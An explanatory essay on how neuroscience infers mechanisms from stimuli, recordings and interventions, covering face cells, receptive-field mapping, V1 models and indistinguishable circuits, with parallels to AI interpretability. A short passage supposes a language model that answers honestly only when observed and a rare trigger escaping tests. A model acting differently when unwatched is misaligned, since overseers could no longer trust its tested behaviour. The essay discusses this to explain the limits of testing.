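# What neuroscience teaches about recovering internal mechanisms from responses and recordings

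## What can be measured in a brain or a network, and what would it mean to know the mechanism?

Many neuroscientists try to work out from measurements how a brain turns sensory input into perception, decisions and movement. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, have a similar job. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, produces a network's inner workings by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well. In both fields, researchers use stimuli, responses and recordings of internal activity to try to identify the mechanism, meaning the system's parts, what each part does, and how the parts are organized to produce the behaviour.

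Cells that respond to faces show that very different mechanisms can produce the same measurements. Macaque monkeys have patches of high-level visual cortex (the inferotemporal cortex) where many cells respond more to faces than to other things. Suppose a researcher records from one such cell while showing the monkey a few hundred photographs, and finds that the cell fires whenever a face appears. At least three circuits would give that result. One matches the picture against the whole layout of a face, with two eyes above a mouth. Another adds up local parts, mostly round eye-like spots, regardless of their position. A third also carries signals about the surroundings, so that a body with something unidentifiable on top is enough to make the cell fire. Ordinary photographs cannot distinguish these circuits because they show the layout, the eyes and the body together.

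Unusual pictures can distinguish between the possible circuits. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, showed eight macaques photographs of objects in which people see an accidental face. They then cut each picture into quarters and shuffled them. Shuffling made the faces much harder for people to see, but the face cells still preferred these pictures to matched pictures of the same kinds of object. The quarters holding the "eyes" accounted for most of the preference, which favours the circuit that detects parts. Yet Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, found that face cells in two monkeys responded to heads hidden under baskets and paper bags. A non-face object drove the cells only when it sat above a body, and the response to a hidden face came about 30 to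 40 milliseconds later than the response to a visible one. These results favour a circuit that uses context. The label "face cell" fits all these results, and the same cell may well take part in more than one of the circuits.

### Four kinds of evidence

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons across junctions called synapses. Researchers often summarize its activity as a firing rate, in spikes per second. In an artificial network the corresponding part is a unit, which is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the total through a nonlinear function, for example one that turns every negative total into zero:

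*a* = *g*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

The result *a* is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next while the activations change. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, notes that this weighted sum is an abstract version of what a real neuron does, which is one reason to expect the same analyses to apply to both.

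The easiest evidence to collect about either system is input-output data, which records what goes in and what comes out but nothing in between. Collecting it from animals is slow. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) trained 139 mice to turn a wheel that moved a visual stimulus to the centre of a screen. The mice chose correctly on about 81% of trials, but a session averaged only 645 trials and performance declined towards the end. An artificial network does not tire, and with any built-in randomness switched off it gives the same output for the same input every time. Outsiders studying a company's chatbot can often get only prompts and replies.

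Recordings measure activity inside a system while it runs. In the mouse study, one of the largest recording efforts so far, twelve laboratories made 699 insertions of Neuropixels probes, thin shafts lined with electrodes, across 279 brain areas. Software sorted the spikes into 621,733 "units", or apparent sources of spikes, some of which were several neurons mixed together. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, or 108 per probe. Most sessions used two probes at once, so a typical session recorded around two hundred well-isolated neurons in a brain of very roughly a hundred million, about two in every million. The hardware is improving, and Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, recorded from 3,072 channels at once in mice, though a channel is a recording site and may pick up several neurons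 or none. In people, researchers mostly rely on functional MRI, which follows blood flow. According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, the smallest volume it typically measures is 27 cubic millimetres, which averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. In an artificial network, a few lines of code save every activation for every input.

Recordings show what varies together. To learn what depends on what, a researcher has to change something inside the system and observe the result. Removing or silencing a part is called ablation, or more often lesioning when the system is a brain. Neuroscientists can also stimulate tissue with current, or use light to excite or silence cells that carry the necessary genes. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) describes fruit fly lines that confine such tools to nearly a single cell type. Interventions sometimes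 contradict what recordings suggest. Meshulam and colleagues point out that experimenters have silenced regions that recordings had tied to a decision and seen little change in behaviour. In an artificial network, anyone with the weights can alter a single connection or activation, rerun the identical input and compare the results. They can also change the training conditions and train a different network.

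The last kind of measurement is the connectome, the complete wiring diagram of a nervous system. The first, for a worm with about 300 neurons, appeared nearly forty years ago, after people spent a decade tracing cells with felt-tip pens on printed electron-microscope images. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* presents the male fruit fly's, which covers 166,691 neurons and took an estimated 44 person-years to proofread. Still, the software that located its synapses had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.81, so about one in five detections was false and about one in five real synapses was missed. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, and Winsor and Katz (2025), in *The wiring diagram of an entire animal*, say its connectome is beyond present computing capacity.

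A finished connectome would still lack much of what a modeller needs. Kyllmann and Keesey stress that the number of synapses between two neurons does not directly give the connection's strength, and that a static map leaves out the chemical signals and learning that change how a circuit behaves. By contrast, someone who downloads an open artificial network has the wiring and the exact strength of every connection before doing any experiment.

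### Models that run from stimulus to activity, and back

Researchers have to analyse recordings to learn anything about faces or decisions from them, and they mostly use two families of model to do so. An encoding model predicts a unit's activity from the stimulus, or from features computed from the stimulus. A decoding model predicts a property of the stimulus, the task or the behaviour from recorded activity.

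One study of face cells used both. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, passed 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects through an image-recognition network and boiled each picture down to a list of 60 numbers, **f**. Their encoding model of a cell was

*r* = **c** · **f**

where *r* is the cell's response and **c** is a list of 60 coefficients, fitted by regression. With only two features the arithmetic fits on one line: if **c** is (3, −1) and a picture scores (2, 1), the predicted response is 3×2 − 1×1 = 5. The coefficients describe the direction in feature space along which the cell's response grows. For decoding, the researchers took the responses of many cells together, **r**, and fitted a matrix *M* so that *M***r** estimated the features of the face the monkey was looking at. An image generator then drew a face from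 the estimate.

A single **c** per cell did not fit responses to both faces and other objects, as it would have if face cells treated faces like any other object. In 20-millisecond slices, the coefficients for faces at first resembled those for objects, but about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the main ones reversed. In the first of the two face patches studied, 62% of cells clearly showed this reversal. A decoder trained on early responses failed completely on late ones. Faceless animal bodies drove the cells harder than some faces did but did not trigger the reversal, which suggests that the cortex does contain some check for faces, though not in the first spikes. Studies that average over a longer window mix the two phases, which may partly explain why findings on face cells seem to disagree.

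Neither equation contains a term for a connection between neurons, so fitting the models could show where and when the change occurred but could not establish which circuit produced it. Shi and colleagues use other evidence to propose that the circuit consists of recurrent connections within the patch. The second patch, further along the pathway, reversed later than the first, so feedback from it is unlikely to have caused the first reversal. Control analyses also ruled out explanations such as adaptation within single cells.

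Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an artificial network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations, uses similar tools, and its researchers call a decoding model a probe. Keller and Eisenmann describe a linear probe that told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using activations from one layer of a small language model, a network that takes in and produces text. They regard the technique as essentially the same as an established method for decoding brain scans. Single units are harder to label. An automated effort they review found good descriptions for more than a thousand units of the language model GPT-2 but failed on the vast majority, partly because many units respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents as directions across many activations.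 A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary item is a candidate feature. Researchers also look for circuits, which are connected sets of components that together carry out a computation.

### What counts as knowing how it works

The goal of all this measurement is understanding, which is hard to define. Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding", which is a good reason to decide what counts as understanding before looking at results.

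The best-known standard comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who in 1982 separated three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. An adder, the part of a computer chip that adds numbers, can be explained at all three. The computational level is what the device does and why. It takes two numbers and returns their sum, and addition is the right operation because, say, a shop's bill must come to the same total whatever order the goods are scanned in. The algorithmic level is how the device represents numbers and the steps it takes. A chip represents 3 as 011 and 1 as 001 and adds them column by column from the right. In the first column, 1 + 1 gives 0, carry 1. In the second, 1 + 0 plus the carry gives 0, carry 1. In the third, the carry alone gives 1. The answer is 100, which is 4. The implementational level is the physical hardware. Jonas and Kording (2017),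 in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, describe a byte-wide adder as made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are each made of a few transistors.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. A child with a pencil can follow the same carrying procedure without transistors. A chip could also add bytes without carrying, by looking up the answer in a stored table of all 65,536 possible pairs. The table and the carrying circuit produce the same sums, but damage would affect them differently. A corrupted table entry makes one sum wrong, while a broken carry link makes every sum that needs it wrong.

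Lindsay argues that neuroscientists usually want something close to the algorithmic level, a simplified series of steps, even when they do not state the goal. The need for this middle level is obvious in artificial networks. Keller and Eisenmann observe that people know a language model's hardware and chose its training objective, yet often cannot explain how it arrives at a given answer. A full account of a mechanism connects the levels by describing the steps and identifying the parts that carry them out.

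Two other standards are more practical. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, proposed that a person understands a system when they can fix a broken one. The essay imagines biologists studying a radio with the methods they use on cells. They would buy many identical radios, shoot metal particles at them from close range, and note which damaged component went with which fault. A catalogue of such faults would not get a broken radio working again. *Can a plant biologist fix a thermostat?* retells a simpler version, in which the biologist removes one transistor, the radio falls silent, and the biologist declares that transistor the most important part. Jonas and Kording, who later tried neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor, add the standard of replacement, under which someone understands a part if they can describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them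 accurately enough for a synthetic component to replace it. Some neuroengineers pursue this for sensory and memory systems.

Repairing a system or replacing one of its parts with a synthetic one is stronger evidence of understanding than a satisfying explanation, but neither shows full understanding. A technician can repair a radio by swapping boards until it plays, without knowing how it works. A synthetic part can match the original on every input and still work differently inside, as a lookup table would if it replaced the circuit that computes carries in addition. Replacement therefore tests a claim about what a part contributes to the whole, but not how the part works.

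That would be enough for many purposes, but AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, often needs more, because testers can try only some of the situations a system will meet. An adder whose table covers only the sums on the examiner's list, and which returns nonsense for the rest, gets the same marks as a real adder. Similarly, one language model might give honest answers because its computations favour honesty in general, and another because they favour whatever earns approval under observation. If both give the same answers in every test, the tests cannot distinguish them, even though the models behave differently when nobody is checking.

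## How does receptive-field mapping describe what a neuron responds to?

Experimenters cannot show a neuron every possible picture, so they have to choose which ones to show. They often vary one property, such as the tilt of a bar, and plot the neuron's average response against it. The resulting graph is called a tuning curve. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006), in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, point out that tuning curves give only a partial view, because the experimenter varies one or two properties and keeps the rest fixed. In receptive-field mapping, the experimenter varies many properties at once by showing random stimuli, then finds the pattern that tended to precede the neuron's spikes. That pattern is an estimate of the neuron's receptive field, the part or pattern of the stimulus that changes its response.

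### Averaging what came before each spike

In the examples that Schwartz and colleagues simulate, the stimulus is a row of eight pixels whose brightness changes at random at every time step. They assume that only six recent steps can affect a spike, so 8 × 6 = 48 numbers describe everything that matters. Call that list of numbers **x**. Each time the neuron fires, the researcher writes down the **x** that came just before, and at the end averages the lists:

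STA = (1/*n*) [**x**(*t*₁) + **x**(*t*₂) + … + **x**(*t*ₙ)]

Here *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the times of the *n* spikes, and STA stands for spike-triggered average. If the average of all the stimuli is not zero, the researcher subtracts it. A pixel that has no effect on the neuron is bright before some spikes and dark before others, so its entry is near zero. A pixel's entry is positive if its brightness makes the neuron fire, and negative if its darkness does.

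To turn this average into a prediction, researchers need a model of how the neuron fires. The usual one is the linear-nonlinear-Poisson model, in which

firing rate = *f*(**k** · **x**)

The filter **k** is a list of weights, one for each number in **x**, and **k** · **x** is the weighted sum. The function *f* turns this sum into a firing rate, for example by replacing negative sums with zero, since a firing rate cannot be negative. "Poisson" means that spikes occur at random at that rate, regardless of when the neuron last fired. Apart from the randomness, a unit in an artificial network does the same arithmetic.

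If the model is right, the spike-triggered average is an unbiased estimate of **k** (apart from its overall size, which *f* can absorb) as long as the stimuli are spherically symmetric, meaning that all stimulus vectors **x** of the same length are equally likely. Gaussian white noise, in which every number is drawn independently from the same bell curve, meets this condition. Any stimulus can be split into a part along **k** and a part at right angles to it, and only the part along **k** affects the firing rate. When the stimuli are symmetric, reversing the right-angled part gives a stimulus that is equally likely and causes just as many spikes, so the right-angled parts cancel in the average and the direction of **k** remains.

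Once the researcher has **k**, they can find *f* by counting. Suppose the weighted sum lies between 1 and 2 in 10% of all time steps, but in 30% of those that preceded a spike. The neuron then fires at three times its average rate when the sum is in that range. The researcher can repeat the count for other ranges to find the rest of *f*, without assuming its shape in advance.

This takes many spikes, because the error in the estimated filter shrinks only with the square root of the number of spikes per stimulus dimension. Schwartz and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 spikes per dimension, from experiments in primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. For 48 dimensions that is 4,800 spikes, or 16 minutes of recording from a cell that fires five times a second. For a patch of 20 by 20 pixels over ten time steps it would be 400,000 spikes,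 or 22 hours.

### A neuron that the average misses

Even with unlimited spikes, the average stimulus before a spike can be zero for a neuron whose firing depends strongly on the stimulus. Suppose there are two inputs, each +1 or −1 at random, so that the stimuli (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are equally common. Neuron A fires whenever the first input is +1. The stimuli before its spikes are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their average is (1, 0), which correctly identifies the first input. Neuron B fires whenever the two inputs match. The stimuli before its spikes are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and their average is (0, 0). B's firing depends entirely on the inputs, but a neuron that fired at random would have the same average.

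The average fails because B responds equally to a stimulus and to its opposite, so the two cancel. The spread of the stimuli around their average does change, however, and the spike-triggered covariance measures it:

*C* = (1/(*n* − 1)) Σ (**x**(*t*ᵢ) − STA)(**x**(*t*ᵢ) − STA)ᵀ

This matrix contains the variance of each input across the stimuli that preceded spikes, and the covariance of each pair of inputs. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of stimuli, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. Across all four stimuli, both inputs have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so both eigenvalues are 1. For neuron B, with enough spikes that *n* − 1 and *n* are practically the same, every entry of the matrix is 1 and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The stimuli that preceded B's spikes have variance 2 along the direction (1, 1), where they sit at the two extremes, and do not vary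 along (1, −1). Both values differ from the variance of 1 across all four stimuli, which reveals the dependence that the average does not show.

In real data, chance alone spreads the eigenvalues out a little. To measure this spread, Schwartz and colleagues shift the whole spike train in time so that it no longer lines up with the stimulus, then repeat the analysis. They do this a thousand times and keep only the directions whose eigenvalues in the unshifted data fall outside the range found in the shifted data.

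Inputs of +1 and −1 keep the arithmetic short here, but in an experiment they can be misleading. A third neuron that fires when 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ is positive has the filter (2, 1). With inputs of ±1, it fires for the same two stimuli as neuron A, so its average is also (1, 0) and misses the effect of the second input, however much data is collected. With Gaussian inputs, the average would point along (2, 1). The covariance is even more sensitive to the choice of stimuli, because only Gaussian stimuli guarantee a correct answer. When Schwartz and colleagues gave binary stimuli to a simulated neuron with two suppressive filters (patterns that reduce firing), the analysis found four, two of them spurious. Similar artifacts have appeared in recordings from real cells.

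### Simple cells, complex cells and the other 85%

Neurons A and B are crude versions of two kinds of cell that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described in V1 in 1962. A simple cell's receptive field has long, narrow regions side by side, some responding to light and others to dark, so the cell fires most to an edge or bar at one angle in one place. A complex cell also fires most to one angle, but it responds similarly to light and dark bars, and their exact position matters less.

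A single filter followed by *f* gives a fair description of many simple cells. For complex cells the standard description is the energy model, which squares the outputs of two filters and adds them:

firing rate ∝ (**k**₁ · **x**)² + (**k**₂ · **x**)²

Both filters are patches of stripes at the same angle, but the stripes of one are shifted by a quarter of a cycle. A picture and its photographic negative give the same squared filter outputs, so the spike-triggered average is flat, as it was for neuron B. B is a one-filter version of this model, since (*x*₁ + *x*₂)² is 4 when the inputs match and 0 when they differ. Schwartz and colleagues simulated an energy-model cell with 50,000 stimuli and 4,298 spikes. The average showed no structure, but two eigenvalues were well above the rest, and their eigenvectors recovered the two filters, or at least mixtures of them.

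The same analysis has worked on real cells. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) reviews experiments in which most complex cells in cat V1 gave two significant eigenvectors, striped and about a quarter-cycle apart, as in the energy model. Some monkey cells needed further filters, including suppressive ones. Newer methods often still divide cells into simple and complex. For example, *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* (Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues, 2024) fits both types with one small neural network. Yet Carandini and colleagues report evidence that simple and complex cells lie on a continuum, and *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* describes many V1 neurons as neither.

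By 2005 researchers were asking how well these models predicted responses to natural scenes, rather than to bars and noise. The usual test is to fit a model on some of the data and predict the rest. No model can predict everything, because a neuron's response varies a little between showings of the same picture. Suppose a neuron's responses have a variance of 100, of which 50 comes from this variation. A model that captures 20 explains 20% of the total variance but 40% of the explainable variance, which is the fairer score.

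Carandini and colleagues' best estimate is that standard models of V1 account for about 40% of the explainable variance in monkeys' responses to natural movies, though the conclusion of their review says about 35%. In V4, a later visual area, preliminary results gave about 10%. Earlier in the visual pathway, a single-filter model captured 81% of the variance in a guinea pig retinal cell's responses, but the stimulus was a flickering spot rather than a natural movie.

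Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that standard models explain even less of V1 once unstudied neurons are counted. Experimenters who lower an electrode into the cortex and listen for spikes tend to find the most active cells. Estimates of the brain's energy use suggest that the average cortical neuron fires only about once a second, well below the rates in many published studies, and Olshausen and Field judged that experimenters may have missed as much as 60% of V1's neurons. If standard models explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the remaining 40%, they account for roughly 12 to 16% of the whole, leaving about 85% unexplained. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Olshausen argued that admitting this would make room for new theories. The 85% is a rough guess, since nobody knew how the missed neurons behaved and the standard models might have explained some of them.

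In the 2005 review, David Tolhurst and Olshausen disagreed about what the models were missing. In his section on simple cells, Tolhurst attributed most failures to the omission of known steps, such as dividing a cell's response by the activity of its neighbours. Olshausen observed that the models sometimes missed bursts of firing altogether and predicted others that never occurred. He thought fixing these errors would take more than small adjustments, and that predicting one neuron's response would require knowing what other neurons in the network were doing.

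### What deep networks have added

Convolutional neural networks now dominate this kind of modelling, as *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026) notes. Such a network slides small filters across a picture, passes the results through a nonlinear function, and gives them to another layer that does the same. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, used one in the following way. They took a network already trained to recognize objects, ran each picture through its first five layers, and fitted one list of weights per neuron to the output. The equation is

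firing rate = exp(**w** · Φ(**x**) + *b*)

where Φ(**x**) is the output of the fifth layer, **w** is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. This is still a linear-nonlinear-Poisson model, except that the filter acts on features of the picture where the older model used its pixels. They also trained a smaller network from scratch on the recordings alone. Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, later reanalysed the same monkey neurons and recorded many more in mice, showing each mouse between 32,440 and 52,868 pictures.

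| Recordings | Model | Share of explainable variance |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey V1, 166 neurons | One filter and a nonlinearity | 16.3% |
| Same | Bank of simple- and complex-cell filters | 45.6% |
| Same | Network trained on the recordings (Cadena and colleagues) | 49.8% |
| Same | Network trained on object recognition (Cadena and colleagues) | 51.6% |
| Same | Two-layer network (Du and colleagues) | 56% |
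| Mouse V1, 14,504 neurons | One filter and a nonlinearity | 31% |
| Same | Two-layer network | 71% |
| Same | Four-layer network | 73% |

The monkey results support the old ideas more than the phrase "85% unexplained" suggests. Most of the improvement over a single filter came from combining simple- and complex-cell filters, and deep networks added 4 to 10 percentage points. Some of that gain also has a familiar explanation. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* added division by the activity of other filters to a simpler model of these neurons, and closed about half the gap between that model and the best deep network. Tolhurst had this sort of extra step in mind. In mice, deep networks do much better than a single filter, but the mouse study also had far more training pictures, and its predictions improved as their number grew.

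These scores are not directly comparable with the 2005 figures. The newer experiments flashed still pictures, while the 40% came from simulated natural viewing, where the image keeps changing. The newer studies also scored only neurons with reliable responses, which were 166 of 262 in the monkeys and 14,504 of 29,608 in the mice. Applying Olshausen and Field's arithmetic very roughly to the mice means multiplying the 49% of neurons scored by the 73% of variance explained, which gives about 36% accounted for. Some of the excluded neurons may have had little to do with vision, and others may have been poorly recorded.

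*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses "digital twins", networks that model individual neurons, so that researchers can test far more images than they could show an animal. A twin qualified if its predictions correlated above 0.4 with a neuron's averaged responses to new images, and 84% of the recorded V1 neurons and 52% of those in V4 had a qualifying twin. These percentages depend heavily on the threshold. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to only 16% of the variance in the averaged responses, so a qualifying twin could still fail to predict most of the variation in its neuron's responses. Even an accurate twin may not work the way the brain does.

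### What a fitted filter establishes

A fitted filter summarizes how a neuron's responses related to the stimuli in the experiment. It cannot predict the effect of anything absent from those stimuli. For example, Schwartz and colleagues note that a model fitted to black-and-white stimuli cannot predict how the neuron responds to colour. Nor can it predict the effect of detail finer than the stimulus pixels.

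The filter can also change when the stimuli do. In the retina, raising the contrast of a flickering light makes the fitted filter weaker and shorter in time, so a model fitted at one contrast does badly at another. Carandini and colleagues describe an experiment that mapped the same V1 neurons with rapid sequences of random gratings and with natural images. The patterns that excited a cell stayed much the same, but those that suppressed it changed, and each filter best predicted responses to the kind of stimulus used to fit it. But Cadena and colleagues found that networks trained on natural pictures and on several kinds of artificial texture predicted responses to one another's test pictures about equally well. The results may be compatible, because the largest changes in the earlier experiment came from the timing of the stimuli, and Cadena and colleagues showed every picture for the same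 60 milliseconds.

Even a filter that predicts well need not correspond to anything in the brain, because different circuits can produce the same responses. For example, if the two filters in the energy model give outputs of 3 and 1, the sum of their squares is 10. If we replace the filters with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, the outputs become 4/√2 and 2/√2, whose squares are 8 and 2, and the total is again 10. The two pairs give equal totals for every stimulus, so no recording of the cell's responses could distinguish them.

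A fitted filter can look unlike any of the neuron's real filters. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a neuron that combined four filters, each tuned to a different angle. Its spike-triggered average was a roughly round spot with a surround of the opposite sign, and it had no preferred angle. In another of their examples, the neuron cannot fire again for a millisecond or two after each spike. A model with no memory of past spikes can imitate this pause only by adding suppressive filters. The model may predict the neuron's responses well, but no inhibitory cells correspond to those added filters.

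For these reasons, Carandini and colleagues separate what a neuron computes from how it computes it, and they prefer models whose stages do not map directly onto anatomy. The stages can still suggest where to look for the mechanism. Du and colleagues predict that the first layer of their model responds like the cells in the thalamus that feed V1, which recordings could test. Some models of the retina have parts that match real cells. The division step in models of V1 shows why such a match should not be assumed. David Heeger proposed this step in 1992, along with a circuit in which neurons with overlapping receptive fields inhibit one another. By 2005 its supporters favoured a very different mechanism, although the arithmetic had hardly changed.

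## Can different mechanisms produce the same responses?

Researchers could replace one proposed mechanism for division in V1 with another because both gave nearly the same responses. Edward Moore had proved in 1956, in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, that anyone who studies a system only from outside faces this problem. Moore considered machines with a finite number of internal states. At each step, the machine receives an input and moves to a new state, which depends on the input and the previous state. The state determines the output.

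A lamp with a push button is a simple example. One machine has two states, on and off, and each press switches between them. A second machine counts presses from 0 to 3, starts again, and lights the lamp at 1 and 3. It has twice as many states, but no sequence of presses can distinguish it from the first. A third machine behaves like the others for a thousand presses and then leaves the lamp off for good. A test of 900 presses would not distinguish it from the other two, but a test of more than a thousand would. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results in that experiment but different results in another.

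Moore also proved that a finite experiment can identify a machine's whole table of states and transitions, apart from the names of the states, under three assumptions. The experimenter knows the largest number of states the machine could have, knows that it can get from any state to any other, and knows that no two states are interchangeable. These assumptions rule out both of the stranger lamps. The table still does not show whether the machine is built from relays or transistors.

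### Two circuits with one output

In many models of neurons, activity varies continuously. The simplest are linear circuits, in which each unit's next activity is a weighted sum of the present activities and the input. If **x** is the list of activities, *u* the input and *y* the output, then

**x**′ = **A** **x** + **B** *u*, and *y* = **C** **x**

where the prime means "at the next step" and **A**, **B** and **C** hold the weights. Now choose any invertible matrix **T** and define new activities **z** = **T** **x**. Invertible means that one can always work back from **z** to **x**. Substituting gives

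**z**′ = (**TAT**⁻¹) **z** + (**TB**) *u*, and *y* = (**CT**⁻¹) **z**

This is another linear circuit with different connections. The two circuits produce the same output for every input, as long as they start in corresponding states. There are infinitely many choices of **T**, and so infinitely many such circuits.

Circuit 1 has two unconnected units, which keep 0.5 and 0.2 of their activity at each step. Both receive the input, and the output is their sum:

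*x*₁′ = 0.5*x*₁ + *u*, *x*₂′ = 0.2*x*₂ + *u*, *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂

Let *z*₁ be the sum of the two activities and *z*₂ their difference, *x*₁ − *x*₂. Then *z*₁′ = 0.5*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂ + 2*u*. Since *x*₁ is half of *z*₁ + *z*₂, and *x*₂ is half of *z*₁ − *z*₂, this becomes 0.35*z*₁ + 0.15*z*₂ + 2*u*. The same substitution for *z*₂ makes the input cancel. The result is Circuit 2, whose two units excite each other and only one of which receives the input:

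*z*₁′ = 0.35*z*₁ + 0.15*z*₂ + 2*u*, *z*₂′ = 0.15*z*₁ + 0.35*z*₂, *y* = *z*₁

If both circuits start at zero and receive a single pulse, *u* = 1, their activities are as follows.

| Steps after the pulse | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Output of Circuit 1 | *z*₁ (output of Circuit 2) | *z*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
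| 4 | 0.125 | 0.008 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.117 |

The outputs mix two decays, at rates 0.5 and 0.2, so a linear circuit needs at least two units to produce them. Rudolf Kalman showed in the early 1960s that two linear circuits with the same input-output behaviour and no superfluous units can differ only by a change of coordinates. But a change of coordinates can add or remove connections between units, so the outputs still don't determine whether the units are connected at all.

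Recording both units distinguishes the two circuits. In Circuit 2, the first unit goes from 2 to 0.7 while the second is at zero, so it keeps 0.35 of its own activity at each step. On its own it would next fall to 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245, but it reaches 0.29. The extra 0.045 must come from the second unit, which was at 0.3, so the weight from the second unit to the first is 0.15. The same calculation on Circuit 1 gives a weight of zero. With noisy data, a researcher would need many more steps and a regression, and would have to assume that no unrecorded unit was contributing.

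Suppose instead that the researcher records only *x*₁, along with the output. The recording (1, 0.5, 0.25, …) fits neither unit of Circuit 2, so it rules that circuit out. It does not rule out Circuit 3:

*x*₁′ = 0.5*x*₁ + *u*, *w*′ = 0.3*x*₁ + 0.2*w* + 2*u*, *y* = *w*

In this circuit, the recorded unit feeds into the hidden unit, *w*, which alone produces the output. In Circuit 1, the recorded unit contributes to the output directly and has no effect on the hidden unit. Both circuits produce the same recorded activity and the same output for every input. Most brain recordings leave far more than one neuron hidden.

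Even a complete recording can miss part of a mechanism if the tests are too narrow. For example, Circuit 1 could have a third unit that responds only to a second input, *s*, and strongly affects the output. If *s* is zero in every test, the unit stays at zero and contributes nothing to the output, whether its outgoing weight is 10 or −10. The researcher therefore can't learn what the unit would do if *s* changed. A rare trigger in an AI system can escape testing in the same way.

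### Two theories of how cells detect motion

Two well-known models of motion vision are related in much the same way as Circuits 1 and 2. Werner Reichardt and colleagues developed the older one in the 1950s from experiments on how insects turn to follow a moving scene. In 1985 Jan van Santen and George Sperling published an elaborated version for human vision, with input filters suited to vertebrate eyes. The other is the motion energy model of Adelson and Bergen (1985), who also worked out how the two models are related.

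Both models can start from the same four signals. Two filters look at neighbouring places in the image, and the output of each goes through a fast and a slow temporal filter. Call the fast signals *A* and *B*, and the slow ones *A*′ and *B*′ (here the prime means "delayed"). A spot that moves from the first place to the second triggers *A* before *B*, so the delayed *A*′ coincides with *B* and their product is large. Motion the other way makes *AB*′ large. The Reichardt detector multiplies the signals and subtracts:

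output = *AB*′ − *A*′*B*

The energy model contains no multiplication of one signal by another. It adds and subtracts the signals to make filters that prefer one direction, squares their outputs, and sums the squares to get a "motion energy" for each direction:

*E*₁ = (*A* + *B*′)² + (*A*′ − *B*)²

*E*₂ = (*A* − *B*′)² + (*A*′ + *B*)²

Expanding the brackets gives the same squares of the individual signals in both lines, so they cancel in the difference. This leaves *E*₁ − *E*₂ = 4(*AB*′ − *A*′*B*), which is four times the Reichardt output. For example, if *A* = 3, *A*′ = 1, *B* = 2 and *B*′ = 4, the Reichardt detector computes 12 − 2 = 10 and the energy model computes 50 − 10 = 40.

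Adelson and Bergen concluded that experiments on visual responses would rarely distinguish the energy model from the Reichardt detector when the stimulus was easy to see. The models are no longer equivalent if the energy model builds its filters from three or more components, or if a threshold comes between the stages. Near the limit of visibility, people detect leftward and rightward motion independently. The energy model accommodates this more easily than the Reichardt detector because it has a separate signal for each direction.

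The models differ in their inner stages, so recordings from the right cells could distinguish them. In *Directionally Selective Complex Cells and the Computation of Motion Energy*, Emerson, Bergen and Adelson (1992) recorded from complex cells in cat V1 while sixteen adjacent bars changed at random between dark, grey and light every 16 milliseconds. They estimated how each cell responded to a single bar, and how much its response to two bars at different places and times differed from the sum of its responses to each bar alone.

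The final stage of either model should give no response to a single flashed bar, because a flash contains equal motion energy in both directions and the subtraction removes it. Reversing the order of a pair of bars should change the sign of the response but not its size. The cat cells, however, responded to single bars, and for motion in the non-preferred direction the interactions between bars roughly cancelled out instead of reversing sign. The only stage in either model that matched the cells was the energy for one direction, before the subtraction. Emerson and colleagues argue that adjusting the Reichardt model's filters could not make it fit, because the mismatch is in the symmetry of the interactions.

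This is good evidence about those cells, but Emerson and colleagues analysed only seven complex cells in detail. Five were selective for direction, and one of those five departed from pure squaring. The main example cell also responded to single bars over too wide an area for the basic model's one pair of filters, so matching it required at least four overlapping copies of the pair. And a cell that fits an intermediate stage of the energy model does not show what later areas do with its signal, so they may still perform the subtraction.

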